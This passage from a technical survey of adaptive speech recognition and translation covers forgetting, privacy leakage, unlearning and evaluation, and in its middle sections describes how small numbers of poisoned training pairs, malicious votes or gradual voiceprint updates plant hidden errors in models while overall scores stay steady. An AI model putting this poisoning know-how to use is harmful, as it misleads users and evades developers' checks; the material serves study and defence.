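Full fine-tuning doubled the errors on other people's speech, and distillation prevented only about a third of the increase. A stronger penalty would not have solved this. In a test with another version of the model, raising the penalty weight λ from 8 to 32 further reduced forgetting but increased the reader's own WER from 7.9% to 8.6%. Freezing all but the top layer protected other speakers much better but lost most of the benefit to the reader.

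The DisConformer appears to avoid the conflict, with two qualifications. Another recogniser produced the readers' transcripts, so their error rates partly measure agreement with that recogniser. More importantly, Diwan and colleagues used only the core to transcribe other people's speech, which rules out forgetting by design. A real product would have to detect that a guest was speaking and switch off the owner's personal part. Diwan and colleagues did not test how many errors the system would make on a guest's speech if that part stayed on.

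## False lessons and leaked data

Forgetting harms a system by accident, but people can also poison an adaptive system, which means deliberately feeding it examples that teach it a chosen error. The system may also leak what it learns from one person to others through its output, stored entries or weights.

### Who can teach the system

The harm depends on whose examples the system accepts and who receives the result.

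| Who supplies the examples | What they can supply | Whose output may change |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Speech, corrections, ratings, word lists | The user's own |
| Someone with brief access to the account or device | The same, for a short time | The user's, until someone removes the change |
| A contributor to a shared memory or model | Corrections and approved sentences | Everyone in the organisation |
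| A visitor to a public service | Ratings and suggested translations | Every user, if the service trains on them |
| A participant in federated learning | Gradients computed on their device | Everyone who receives the common model |

Someone with brief access to a system can do more harm to a stored memory than to weights that learn slowly. A false entry in a word list can take effect immediately and last for years, while one false correction may hardly change the weights. But the owner can find the false entry by reading the list.

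In federated learning, the server averages the gradients from K phones. If it accepts gradients of any size, one phone can outweigh all the others. The usual protection is to shorten any gradient g that is longer than a limit C:

g ← g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. One phone can then move the weights by at most ηC/K in a round. With 1,000 phones, that is a thousandth of the largest possible step, although someone who controls many phones has more influence. The limit can also hurt honest users whose speech is unusual. A model makes more errors on their speech, which tends to produce larger gradients, so the server may shorten the updates that would help them.

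Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how quickly the public can teach a shared system bad behavior. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours online because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets.

### A wrong phrase behind a steady score

Poisoning can be much harder to notice than it was with Tay. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a German-to-English system on 29.6 million sentence pairs. They added pairs that translated the German word for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant", then tested the system on sentences containing that German word.

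| Poisoned pairs | Share of training data | Sentences with the planted error | BLEU on a general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Not reported | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

BLEU stayed almost the same because few test sentences contain any given phrase. Suppose a test has 2,000 sentences of 20 words each, and two of them contain the phrase. An extra word in each of those two creates at most eight wrong four-word runs among about 34,000. Testing only sentences about immigrants would not have helped either, because in a smaller experiment, BLEU on such sentences rose as the researchers added poisoned pairs. This was probably because the rest of each pair was useful training data on the subject. A developer would have to look for the wrong phrase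 itself.

Attacks on fine-tuning needed far fewer poisoned examples. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a strong existing system on about 197,000 sentence pairs, 32 poisoned pairs were enough to plant the error in nearly 80% of the relevant sentences. This matters because many adaptive products learn from customers by fine-tuning.

An attacker may not need to supply translations. Developers often create extra sentence pairs by machine-translating ordinary target-language text back into the source language. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, poisoned only the ordinary text. Adding 1,024 carefully chosen sentences to five million could make the system put an insult before Albert Einstein's name. The poisoned system scored 33.5 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 33.1 for the clean system. A cruder selection of 1,024 sentences worked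 in only 0.7% of cases.

Both studies used older, dedicated translation models, so the exact thresholds they found may not apply to current language models. But later research on user feedback suggests that the basic weakness remains.

### Malicious votes and stored preferences

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether votes alone can teach a language model false facts. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but not write the answers. The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of them malicious. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time when given two options. After training, it chose such claims up to 65% of the time, while its score on a general knowledge test changed little.

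The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 malicious examples to 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. A service therefore can't assume that feedback from honest users will outweigh an attacker's.

Teaching the model to give a false fact in response to open questions about the animal or the news was much harder. It mostly kept to its earlier answers, and even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. But with the original 10% share of malicious examples, it wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback shifts a model between behaviors it already has more easily than it adds new knowledge. If so, votes could probably shift a model between two familiar translations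 more easily than they could teach it an invented one.

The training method also matters. With a second method, the figures were about 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. These effects are far smaller than those from the first method, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

Attackers can also steer stored preferences gradually. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes planting posts in five stages in a recommendation system used by language-model agents. The agents liked many of the early posts, and after 179 to 248 of the 400 rounds, posts from the last stage filled five of the ten places in their feeds. An assistant that infers preferences from a user's choices could be steered in a similar way, though the experiment did not involve speech or translation.

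### Suspected vandalism in public translators

Public translation services invite corrections from strangers. According to Google's *Submit Translate feedback*, anyone can rate a translation as good or poor and suggest a replacement. People therefore often blame strange translations on vandals, but the best-known cases remain unproven.

Google Translate once translated the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into Russian as "Mordor", the dark land in Tolkien's novels, and "Russians" as "occupiers". Google said the errors arose automatically (BBC, *Google translated Russia to 'Mordor' in 'automated' error*), and Gizmodo reported that user suggestions were supposedly not the cause.

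In June 2019, people noticed that Google Translate changed "sad" to "happy" when translating "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China". Rappler reported that Agence France-Presse reproduced the error, but that the translation was correct an hour later. In a reply to the forum user Jimmy Lin 6360 (2019), Google said that automatic systems can mistakenly turn a negative into a positive. Taiwan News covered similar errors, and most people who commented on them blamed volunteers' suggestions without proof.

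The output alone cannot settle a dispute over whether a translation error was planted, because a planted error and an accidental one can be identical. Google would have to trace which examples influenced the translation. User suggestions may not be the only way errors get in, since the company told Newsweek that user queries also helped determine translations and autocomplete suggestions.

### Voiceprints that move

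An assistant shared by several people may identify the speaker before opening that person's stored memory. It compares a voiceprint, a list of numbers computed from the new recording, with the ones it has stored. Because voices change, some systems also update the stored voiceprint. Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition*, tested a rule that moves the stored voiceprint c towards a new sample x whenever their similarity exceeds a threshold:

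c ← (1 − α)c + αx

The threshold limits how far each sample can differ from the current voiceprint, not from the original one. A series of accepted samples can therefore move the voiceprint a long way, even if each step is small.

Suppose the system accepts samples within a distance of 1, another person's voice is at a distance of 2, and α is 0.1. Each accepted sample at the edge of the range moves the voiceprint by 0.1. After ten such samples in the same direction, the other person's normal voice is within range. If the system gives every sample equal weight and has already stored 100, the same shift takes about 170 samples. Equal weighting makes the system harder to mislead but slower to adapt to changes in its owner's voice.

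The evidence on deliberate, gradual poisoning comes from face recognition rather than voice recognition. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) simulated attackers who got a face recogniser to accept a series of altered images. Attackers who knew the recogniser's network succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts, while attackers without that knowledge succeeded in about 15%. The recogniser's normal error rates hardly changed. These rates do not carry over to speech, because producing voices between an impostor's and an owner's may be easier or harder than altering images.

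Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, studied a more abrupt attack on voice systems. They replaced half of a new user's enrolment recordings with an impostor's, and the system then accepted the impostor in 80% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model and data. The attack took place during enrolment, so the study doesn't show how easily later updates could change a voiceprint.

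Updates can also go wrong without an attacker. Sholokhov and colleagues simulated households of four to ten people and added speech from guests. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often. Updating reduced one recogniser's equal error rate against guests from 4.1% to 3.1%, but raised an older recogniser's from 9.6% to 26.9%. Updating the older recogniser with perfect knowledge of who was speaking would have lowered its rate to 8.0%, so the harm came from learning from the wrong people. The researchers had set the acceptance threshold on different recordings, which shows how a threshold that works in one room may fail in another.

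Requiring a closer match to update a voiceprint than to recognise a speaker can reduce the danger. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,113 spoken questions about the speaker's own past conversations. The system recognised a speaker at a similarity of 0.489 or above but updated the voiceprint only at 0.58 or above. The table shows the results with clean audio. An answer counts as correct only if the system also opened the right person's memory.

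| When the voiceprint changes | Right memory opened | Wrong memory opened | Refused | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4,084 | 0 | 29 | 71.4% |
| After every match | 3,993 | 115 | 5 | 73.4% |
| Only after a close match | 4,110 | 0 | 3 | 75.3% |
| Never, but every accepted sample is stored | 3,993 | 116 | 4 | 73.6% |

In tests that simulated changes of room and microphone, storing every sample gave slightly more correct answers than using the stricter threshold (72.4% versus 71.8%). But it also opened the wrong memory 116 times, which never happened with the stricter threshold. A developer who compared only correct answers would therefore have chosen the system that exposed other people's information.

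The voices were synthetic, and no one was trying to fool the system. The threshold also needs careful tuning, because at 0.54 instead of 0.58 the system opened the wrong memory 32 times. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) describes a meeting transcriber with similar safeguards. The transcriber recognises a speaker at a similarity of 0.5, but adds to the person's profile only at 0.7 and only from clean speech.

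Never updating a voiceprint isn't a safe alternative for real voices. Zhang and colleagues also tested recordings of 373 people, using a threshold that let in about 2% of impostors. A fixed voiceprint wrongly rejected its owner's recordings 29.8% of the time within a day and 55.6% of the time after about a year.

### What a personal model reveals

A word list can reveal the names of a doctor's patients to anyone who opens it. A shared translation memory can also leak text during ordinary translation, without anyone opening it. For example, a manager might have stored a translation of "We will close the Lyon plant in May". If a colleague then translates "We will close the Lyon plant in June", a system that reuses close matches, as DeepL's does, might return the stored sentence and reveal the confidential date.

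Weights are harder to read, but they also carry information. Many translation networks have an adjustable offset for each token in the vocabulary, which makes that token more or less likely everywhere. For one sentence, the gradient for the offset of token v is:

g_v = (total probability the model gave v) − (number of times v occurs in the correct translation)

Suppose a post-edit contains "Nguyen" once, as a single token, and the model had given it a total probability of 0.1. The gradient for "Nguyen" is then −0.9. "Miller" does not occur in the post-edit and had a total probability of 0.02, so its gradient is +0.02. Only words that occur can have a negative gradient, and it is most negative for unexpected words such as names. Sending these gradients from a phone to a server can therefore reveal a name even though the text never leaves the phone.

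Averaging gradients from many phones blurs these traces, and secure aggregation lets the server recover only the total, not any one phone's contribution. A personal model's gradients aren't averaged with other users'. Anyone who has both the personal model and the base model can subtract the base weights from the personal ones, and after a single training step the difference is −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. A file containing only a user's adapter may therefore need the same protection as the recordings.

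A personal model's accuracy can also reveal who its owner is, because a fine-tuned recogniser may be far more accurate for its owner than for other people, as in the LibriContinual experiment. Someone with a recording could test whether the model transcribes it unusually well and guess whether the speaker is the owner. A model that is much better than its base model at disordered speech may also reveal that its owner has a health condition.

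Voiceprints identify people more directly. Zhang and colleagues warn that replacing a speaker's name with an anonymous label does not make the voice anonymous, because their voiceprint can still link recordings of the same person.

### What a model memorises

Rare phrases are the most at risk of being memorised, because few other examples affect how the model treats them. Suppose a recogniser gives a patient's surname a probability of 0.1% after the word "patient". In the simple two-option model used earlier for pseudo-labels, each training step raises the log-odds by η(1 − p). With η = 1, eight steps on the same recording raise the probability from 0.1% to 56%. If someone else then uses the profile and mumbles after "patient", the recogniser may write that surname.

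In one of Xu and colleagues' poisoning tests, 16 examples in a training set of about 197,000 pairs were enough to plant a rare phrase in over 60% of the relevant translations. Wang and colleagues found that once a heavily poisoned model had started the planted phrase, it gave little attention to the corresponding source words, which suggests that it had memorised the whole phrase. A model could memorise a user's private phrase in the same way if the user dictated it repeatedly, without any attacker.

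A speech recogniser could also output memorised text during silence. Akeret's adapted version of Whisper wrote common, harmless phrases from its training data when there was no speech, but a recogniser trained on one person's dictation might write something private.

### Why deleting a recording is not enough

Deleting a recording stops the system from training on it again, but does not reverse the training that has already happened. Suppose a model starts with weights w₀ and learns from two recordings in turn. If g₁ and g₂ are their gradients, the weights become:

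w₁ = w₀ − ηg₁(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − ηg₂(w₁)

Without the first recording, the result would have been w₂′ = w₀ − ηg₂(w₀). The difference is:

w₂ − w₂′ = −ηg₁(w₀) − η[g₂(w₁) − g₂(w₀)]

An engineer who had saved the first gradient could undo the first term, but the second term would remain because the first recording also changed what the model learned from the second recording. After thousands of updates, the effects are too entangled to subtract.

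The reliable remedy is to restore the weights saved before the model trained on the recording and repeat the later training without it. This is practical for a small personal model if the later examples still exist, but retraining a large base model is much more expensive. Deleting a personal adapter removes everything it learned, including the useful adaptation, unless the base model was also trained on the same data.

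Further training can hide what a model learned earlier. When Xu and colleagues poisoned a model during its original training and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the planted error appeared in at most 3% of the relevant translations on average. But the clean data had more than 360,000 sentence pairs, far more than one translator would supply. An error that no longer appears in the output may also have left traces in the weights.

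When a user asks for their data to be deleted, a company can also miss some of it if the system has split that person into several profiles and the company removes only one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with clean audio, the system that never updated its voiceprints created 3.2 profiles per speaker, and the one with the stricter threshold created 1.9. With simulated changes of room and microphone, these figures rose to 6.8 and 3.7.

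### What the defences cost

A poisoned example can look like a good one, so filtering, the most obvious defence against poisoning, can miss it. Xu and colleagues planted sentence pairs in web pages and collected them with standard software set to a strict quality filter. The software kept 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the clean ones, so it discarded more than half of the clean pairs and only a slightly larger share of the poisoned ones.

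Specialised detectors do better, but they can still raise many false alarms. Li and colleagues trained one that distinguished about 95% of attacked voice accounts from normal ones. Suppose it classifies 95% of each kind correctly and one account in 1,000 has been attacked. Among 100,000 accounts, it would find 95 of the 100 attacked ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Lovisotto and colleagues instead looked for updates that kept moving a face template in the same direction. Their method caught over 99% of attacks after two altered images, but its equal error rate was 7% to 14%, so it could block many legitimate updates.

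Adding trusted examples also helps. When Xu and colleagues included 16 correct translations of the targeted word, an attacker needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to succeed 80% of the time. This could protect a company's most sensitive terms, but nobody can list every phrase an attacker might choose. Wang and colleagues instead repeated all the trusted sentence pairs during training. This gave partial protection on a small system but lowered BLEU by more than 2 points. On the larger system, the attack still worked 43% of the time when the trusted data was repeated eight times.

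Limiting how much feedback counts from each contributor helps because an attack's success depends heavily on the number of malicious examples. If an attack needs 100 votes and a service counts only one vote per account on a topic, the attacker needs 100 accounts. But this limit also discards repeated feedback from the service's most helpful users. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes a way to certify how much an attacker can affect a model that learns continuously, even if the attacker reacts to each update. Its test on human ratings used a simple scoring model, not a complete language model.

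Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about one person from a trained model. It requires that, for any set of possible results S:

P(S with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(S without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee. The same limit restricts how much one person can poison the model, but this protection weakens when many accounts act together.

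To achieve this in federated learning, the server can limit each gradient to length C and add random noise to the total. If the noise for each of d weights has a standard deviation of C, its overall length after averaging over K phones is about:

C × √d / K

Google trained 40 million weights in its production study. With 1,000 phones, the noise would be about 6.3C long, while the average gradient can be at most C long. With 100,000 phones, the noise would be 0.06C long. With 1,000 phones and a 400,000-weight adapter, it would be 0.6C long. Noise partly cancels over many rounds, but each round also reveals a little more about the participants.

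This protection suits a shared model much better than a personal one. With K = 1, the noise would overwhelm the signal, and a model that contained no information about its user could not adapt to that user. Differential privacy could instead hide individual recordings within one person's data, but a name that occurs in hundreds of recordings might still leak.

Keeping each user's data and adapter separate prevents one person's false corrections or private phrases from reaching others through a shared model. It also means that 20 translators with separate models may each have to correct the same new term. A company could share only reviewed terms, but someone would have to check each one for errors and confidential information.

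## Measuring a system that differs between users and days

Before releasing a recogniser, a developer can test it on recordings of many speakers and get a single figure, such as a word error rate (WER) of 10%. That figure describes only the base model. After the first update, every user has a different model, and the developer has tested none of them. A product that retrains nightly for 100,000 users can produce 100,000 untested models a day.

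Testing a few of these models would not be enough, because they diverge, as Domingo and colleagues found with engines that started from identical weights. A model that does well in spring may also do badly by autumn, so developers need to measure each model over time.

### Scoring each output before learning from it

One approach tests the system on the person's own work. *Evaluating the Learning Curve of Domain Adaptive Statistical Machine Translation Systems* (Bertoldi, Cettolo and colleagues, 2012) describes a procedure that works through a document in blocks. The system translates each block, and a program scores the output against the correct translation before the system learns from it.

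One study scored an older kind of adaptive translation engine on about 57,000 words of English computing documents, in blocks of about 1,000 words. The scores varied widely because some blocks were harder than others. Subtracting a static engine's score on the same block removes much of this variation. Without that comparison, a low score on one day may only mean that the day's text was harder.

A running score over all blocks so far is smoother, but it reacts slowly. If TER has averaged 50 over 50 blocks and then doubles to 100 in the next block, the running score rises only to 51. To notice sudden damage, a developer has to look at the recent blocks separately.

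### The learning curve as one number

To summarise the trend, Bertoldi and colleagues fit a curve that manufacturers use to describe how workers speed up with practice:

y = a × x^b

Here x is the number of the block, y is the error score, a is the error on the first block, and b is the rate of learning. They convert b into a "percentage slope":

S = 100 × 2^b

Each time the number of blocks doubles, the error changes to S% of its previous value. With S = 97, a TER of 50 on the first block becomes 48.5 on the second and about 41.6 on the 64th. A slope S of 100 means no learning, and a higher one means the system is getting worse.

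| System | Slope, separate blocks | Slope, running score |
|---|---|---|
| Static engine | 100.4 | 100.3 |
| Adaptive engine | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| Engine trained only on the new text | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| The same, but learning from each block before translating it | 107.2 | 107.4 |

The last row shows why the order of testing and learning matters. That engine had learned from the answers before the test, so the test mainly measured how well it remembered them. Its results got worse as it learned more text because the current block made up a shrinking share of what it had learned.

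The slope measures how much an engine improves, not how well it translates. The engine trained only on the new text had a slightly better slope than the full adaptive engine, but it started with almost no knowledge and so had more room to improve. Bertoldi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ordinary scores as well.

The curve can only rise or only fall, which is a more serious weakness for safety. If a model improves for months and then starts to collapse, the fitted slope may still indicate improvement. The researchers also shuffled the sentences to make the blocks similar, but a real translator moves from one subject to another.

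### Repeating fixed tests

Testing a system only on a user's recent work cannot detect the loss of an ability that the user has not needed recently. A developer can check for such losses by repeating the same tests after successive updates. Etchegoyhen and colleagues did this with the user's text, other text from the same domain and general text. Because the tests stay the same, a change in the score comes from the model.

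Bertoldi and colleagues also checked whether their engine remembered earlier documents. They let it learn from the first two thirds of each of six documents and kept the rest for testing. After learning from all six, it scored about as well on each held-out part as it had during adaptation. This is reassuring about its average quality, but an average could still hide phrases that the engine used to translate correctly and now mistranslates.

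For speech, a fixed test should contain recordings and wording that the model has not trained on. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), a study of systems that recognise speech from video of the face, is a careful example. The researchers held out three of each speaker's 12 recordings and removed any sentence that also occurred in the training recordings. They also used 1,786 utterances from 50 other people to check whether adapting the model to one speaker made it worse for others.

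They chose 12 speakers for whom the base model did badly and eight more at random. The random group is a useful check because the high error rates of the first 12 may partly have been bad luck on the first test. Those speakers' scores would then tend to improve on new recordings even if the model stayed the same.

Fixed tests also become outdated. If a person's speech has deteriorated since the test recordings were made, for example, a model would score well for recognising a voice the person no longer has. The developer has to add recent recordings but keep the old ones so that scores remain comparable.

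### How soon the system reuses a corrected term

Translators care about how often they must correct the same mistake, which BLEU does not measure directly. Simianer, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Measuring Immediate Adaptation Performance for Neural Machine Translation*, propose two measures that do. Both ignore common words such as "the" and look for the remaining words of the reference translation in the machine's output:

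R0 = words translated correctly at their first occurrence / all first occurrences

R1 = words translated correctly at their second occurrence / all second occurrences

In one example, the correct translations of two sentences are "The dog bites the lady" and "The man bites the dog". The system produces "A terrier bites the person" and then "The dog bites the man". Of the four words that occur for the first time ("dog", "bites", "lady" and "man"), it gets two right, so R0 is 50%. It gets both repeated words right, so R1 is 100%. The second translation reverses who bites whom, but these measures ignore word order, so they can only supplement other scores.

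The researchers at LILT simulated post-editing of English-to-German software documentation. The table shows three of their systems. The "limited" one restricts how many weights can change.

| System | BLEU | R0 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 39.3% | 44.9% |
| All weights adapted | 47.0 | 35.8% | 55.0% |
| Limited number of weights adapted | 46.3 | 40.3% | 48.6% |

Adapting all the weights gave the best reuse of corrected words but made the system worse at words that had not yet come up. A developer who compared only BLEU would have seen a large improvement and missed this loss. R0, which measures performance on words that had not yet come up, also fell with full adaptation on the other four datasets.

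Learning from one noisy segment in the software text made the fully adapted system's cumulative R0 drop sharply relative to the static engine's. R0 never recovered, while BLEU dipped by only 4%.

A similar measure for dictation could be how often the recogniser gets a name right the first time the user says it after correcting it. The developer would also have to count how often the name appears when nobody said it, because otherwise a recogniser that wrote the name everywhere would score perfectly.

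### Outputs that were right before an update

An update can fix more errors than it causes and still break things the user relied on. A negative flip is an output that was right before an update and wrong after it. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 short voice commands right, and the new one fixes 30 of the old errors but fails on 20 commands that used to work. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, even though the update caused 20 negative flips.

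Papers divide the number of new errors by different totals. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the outputs that were right before the update, which here gives 20/900, or 2.2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses all outputs, which gives 2.0%, and also the new model's errors, which gives 20/90, or 22%. The last figure is the most informative for a user, because it shows that the update introduced more than a fifth of the new model's errors.

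Sheng and Lu studied updates of open language models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On a small programming test, the old models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new ones failed on 10 to 17 of those. On multiple-choice questions, the new errors tended to occur where the old model had low confidence, but on the programming test its confidence predicted them little better than chance. Testing an updated speech recogniser only on phrases where the old version had low confidence could therefore miss many new errors.

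*MUSCLE* (2024) found that new errors were more common when an update brought little overall improvement. This could matter for personal models, whose later updates often bring small gains. But the study compared published versions of language models, and a nightly update may change far fewer outputs.

Counting flips is harder for translation, where a change may replace one good wording with another. In *MUSCLE*, a score based on word overlap also showed many negative flips in summaries, partly because small changes affect it. A translator might get a more useful count by checking how many approved terms the system used to translate correctly but now gets wrong.

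### How many words one user would need

All these measures run into the same difficulty, which is that one person supplies little data. Suppose a recogniser's true word error rate rises from 10% to 11%. The number of words needed to detect the rise is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is:

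n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) / 0.0001 ≈ 14,700 words

The developer needs this many words for each version, with a correct transcript. Someone who dictates 200 words a day would take more than 70 days to supply them. If the system updates every night, the test would measure a mixture of more than 70 versions.

Large failures are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise in error rate from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 words, or one day of use. A single user's data can therefore reveal a collapse quickly, but not slow drift.

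Running both versions on the same recordings greatly reduces the number of words needed, because a hard sentence is usually hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons for language models. Only words on which the two versions differ affect the result. If f is the share of words that become wrong and g is the share that become right, the formula is:

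n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f + g − (f − g)²] / (f − g)²

If 2% of words become wrong and 1% become right, the error rate again rises by one point, but the test needs only about 2,300 words, or 12 days. Pairing shortens the test more when the two versions are more similar, and wouldn't shorten it at all if their errors were unrelated. It also requires the developer to keep the old model and the user's recordings.

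Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A cold, a noisy train or an unfamiliar subject can cause many errors in a row, so 200 words from one bad afternoon hold less information than 200 words from 20 different days. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, account for this by dividing the test into blocks of related recordings, such as conversations. They draw blocks at random until they have as many as the original test, with some repeated and others left out, and calculate the difference in WER between the two recognisers on the drawn blocks. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

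On two real sets of conversations and meetings, this made the confidence intervals about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as those calculated by treating every utterance as independent. In a simulation with strong clustering, the ordinary method's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so offsetting a doubling in width takes four times as many words. The table applies this to the example.

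| Effect of clustering on the interval | Different recordings for each version | Same recordings for both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,700 words each (74 days) | 2,300 words (12 days) |
| 1.5 times as wide | 33,100 words each (166 days) | 5,300 words (26 days) |
| Twice as wide | 58,900 words each (295 days) | 9,400 words (47 days) |

These figures are only a guide. Liu and Peng's data came from many speakers. Words within an utterance are also related, which would increase the figures further. Their method also needs many blocks, and a user who has dictated on ten days has supplied only ten blocks.

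Testing many users also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 100,000 unchanged models at the 5% level, about 5,000 will seem to have changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for repeated comparisons and calculate sample sizes for paired tests. But the correction sets a stricter standard for each comparison, so detecting harm to any one user takes even more data.

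### Corrections and practice

Scoring a system against its user's corrections introduces a bias, because the user starts from the system's own output. A translator who sees an acceptable draft often leaves it alone, even if they would have written something different. An adaptive engine can therefore score well against post-edits of its own output without being much closer to an independent translation. This may be one reason the gain in the Heidelberg study was much larger against post-edits than against published patents.

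With dictation, an error rate measured from the user's corrections also depends on how carefully the user checks the text. If the user starts to trust the recogniser and corrects fewer of its errors, the measured rate falls even though the recogniser has not improved. To avoid this, a developer could, with the user's permission, ask someone who has not seen the output to transcribe a random sample of the recordings.

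People also get better at using a system. Karimova and colleagues found that practice over five days saved students far more time than adaptation did. Comparing a user's first month with their sixth would combine both effects and so overstate how much the system had improved.

*On the Evaluation of Adaptive Machine Translation for Human Post-Editing* (Bentivogli, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2016) reports a field test designed to reduce such biases. Sixteen professional translators edited machine translations of legal and computing texts from English into Italian or French. Each translator edited the same document with both a static and an adaptive engine, so differences between translators could not explain the result. Adaptation reduced editing by up to 10.6%. Human assessment also showed that the adaptive engine's suggestions were better and that the finished translations did not differ significantly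 in quality. The check on the finished translations matters because translators could also have edited less by letting more errors through.

Translators who edit the same document twice may remember their first version. Karimova and colleagues therefore gave the two versions of each document to different students, which removes the memory effect but reintroduces differences between people. Randomly assigning half of the translators to start on each engine would help separate the effects of adaptation from those of practice. Domingo and colleagues' trial, in which one inexperienced translator was slower with the adaptive engine, was too small for random assignment to work well.

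Both the Heidelberg study and Bentivogli and colleagues used a statistical method called a linear mixed-effects model. In simplified form, the Heidelberg version is:

result = average + effect of adaptation + effect of the day + differences between users + differences between sentences + chance

The model also lets the effect of adaptation vary between users and sentences. The estimated gain in BLEU, measured against each student's own post-edits, averaged 6.7 points for the whole group. For six of the students it ranged from 3.1 to 15.0 points, and few of them were close to the average.

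### Testing on users' own devices

A developer can measure personal models without collecting anyone's private data by running the test on each device. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) did this in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* for the model that suggests the next word on Google's phone keyboard. Each phone split its stored text by date, using the first 80% for training and the last 20% for testing. It scored the base model on the test text, then fine-tuned a copy and scored that too. The phone uploaded the change in score, and a server combined the changes from all the phones into a chart of gains and losses.

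With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. Other settings made a large share of users worse off. The average alone does not show how gains and losses are spread across users. In one comparison, raising the learning rate reduced the average gain from 1.8 points to 1.5 but increased the share of users who gained at least two points from 29% to 39%. The higher rate also tended to produce more large losses.

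The method is harder to use for speech. A keyboard can check its prediction as soon as the user types the next word, but a phone has no correct transcript of what its owner said. It has only the text the user kept, including any errors they missed. The server also receives scores instead of sentences, so engineers cannot tell whether a new error is a misspelt name or a wrong dose.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because phones take part only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Unless users report their accent or disability, the developer cannot tell whether the losses fall mainly on one group. Wang and colleagues did not deploy the personal models, so they could not measure how people would respond to them.

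### Who gains and who loses

Suppose adaptation reduces the WER by three points for 80 users and raises it by five for the other 20. The average improvement of 1.4 points doesn't show that a fifth of users would have been better off without the update. *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) therefore proposes reporting the share of users who improve, the average gain among them and the average loss among the rest.

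In *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2022), adaptation to individual users' text always improved accuracy on the training examples but reduced it on new examples for some users. Whether a particular user gained or lost could depend on the random numbers used in training, so the same user could gain in one run and lose in another. Standard protections against overfitting did not solve the problem. A developer would have to train a model several times to learn whether adaptation helps a particular user.

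*Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (Katkov and Liotta, 2026) gives the clearest recent picture of how the benefits of adaptation vary in speech recognition. Katkov and Liotta adapted Whisper to individual contributors to Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, using 200 short recordings from each. Whisper's medium version had an average WER of 6.9% on the whole collection, but 19.7% for the most difficult tenth of eligible contributors. For comparison, they trained one shared adapter on the recordings of all the selected contributors. The table shows how much each adapter reduced the WER, in percentage points.

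| Whisper version | Adapter | Hardest 10% | Middle 20% | Easiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Shared | 8.08 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Small | Personal | 6.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Medium | Shared | 6.66 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Medium | Personal | 5.06 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Almost all the benefit went to people whose speech Whisper had transcribed poorly, and the shared adapter did better than the personal ones. Much of a personal adapter's improvement may therefore come from learning the microphones, accents or transcription style that many contributors share, rather than one person's voice. A study that compares a personal model only with the base model cannot separate these effects.

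The shared adapter had far more training data, so the result does not mean that a person's own recordings are useless. Katkov and Liotta also ranked contributors by Whisper's errors on held-out recordings. Some contributors in the hardest group will have had unusually bad results by chance, so the ranking probably exaggerates that group's gains, though it should do so about equally for both adapters.

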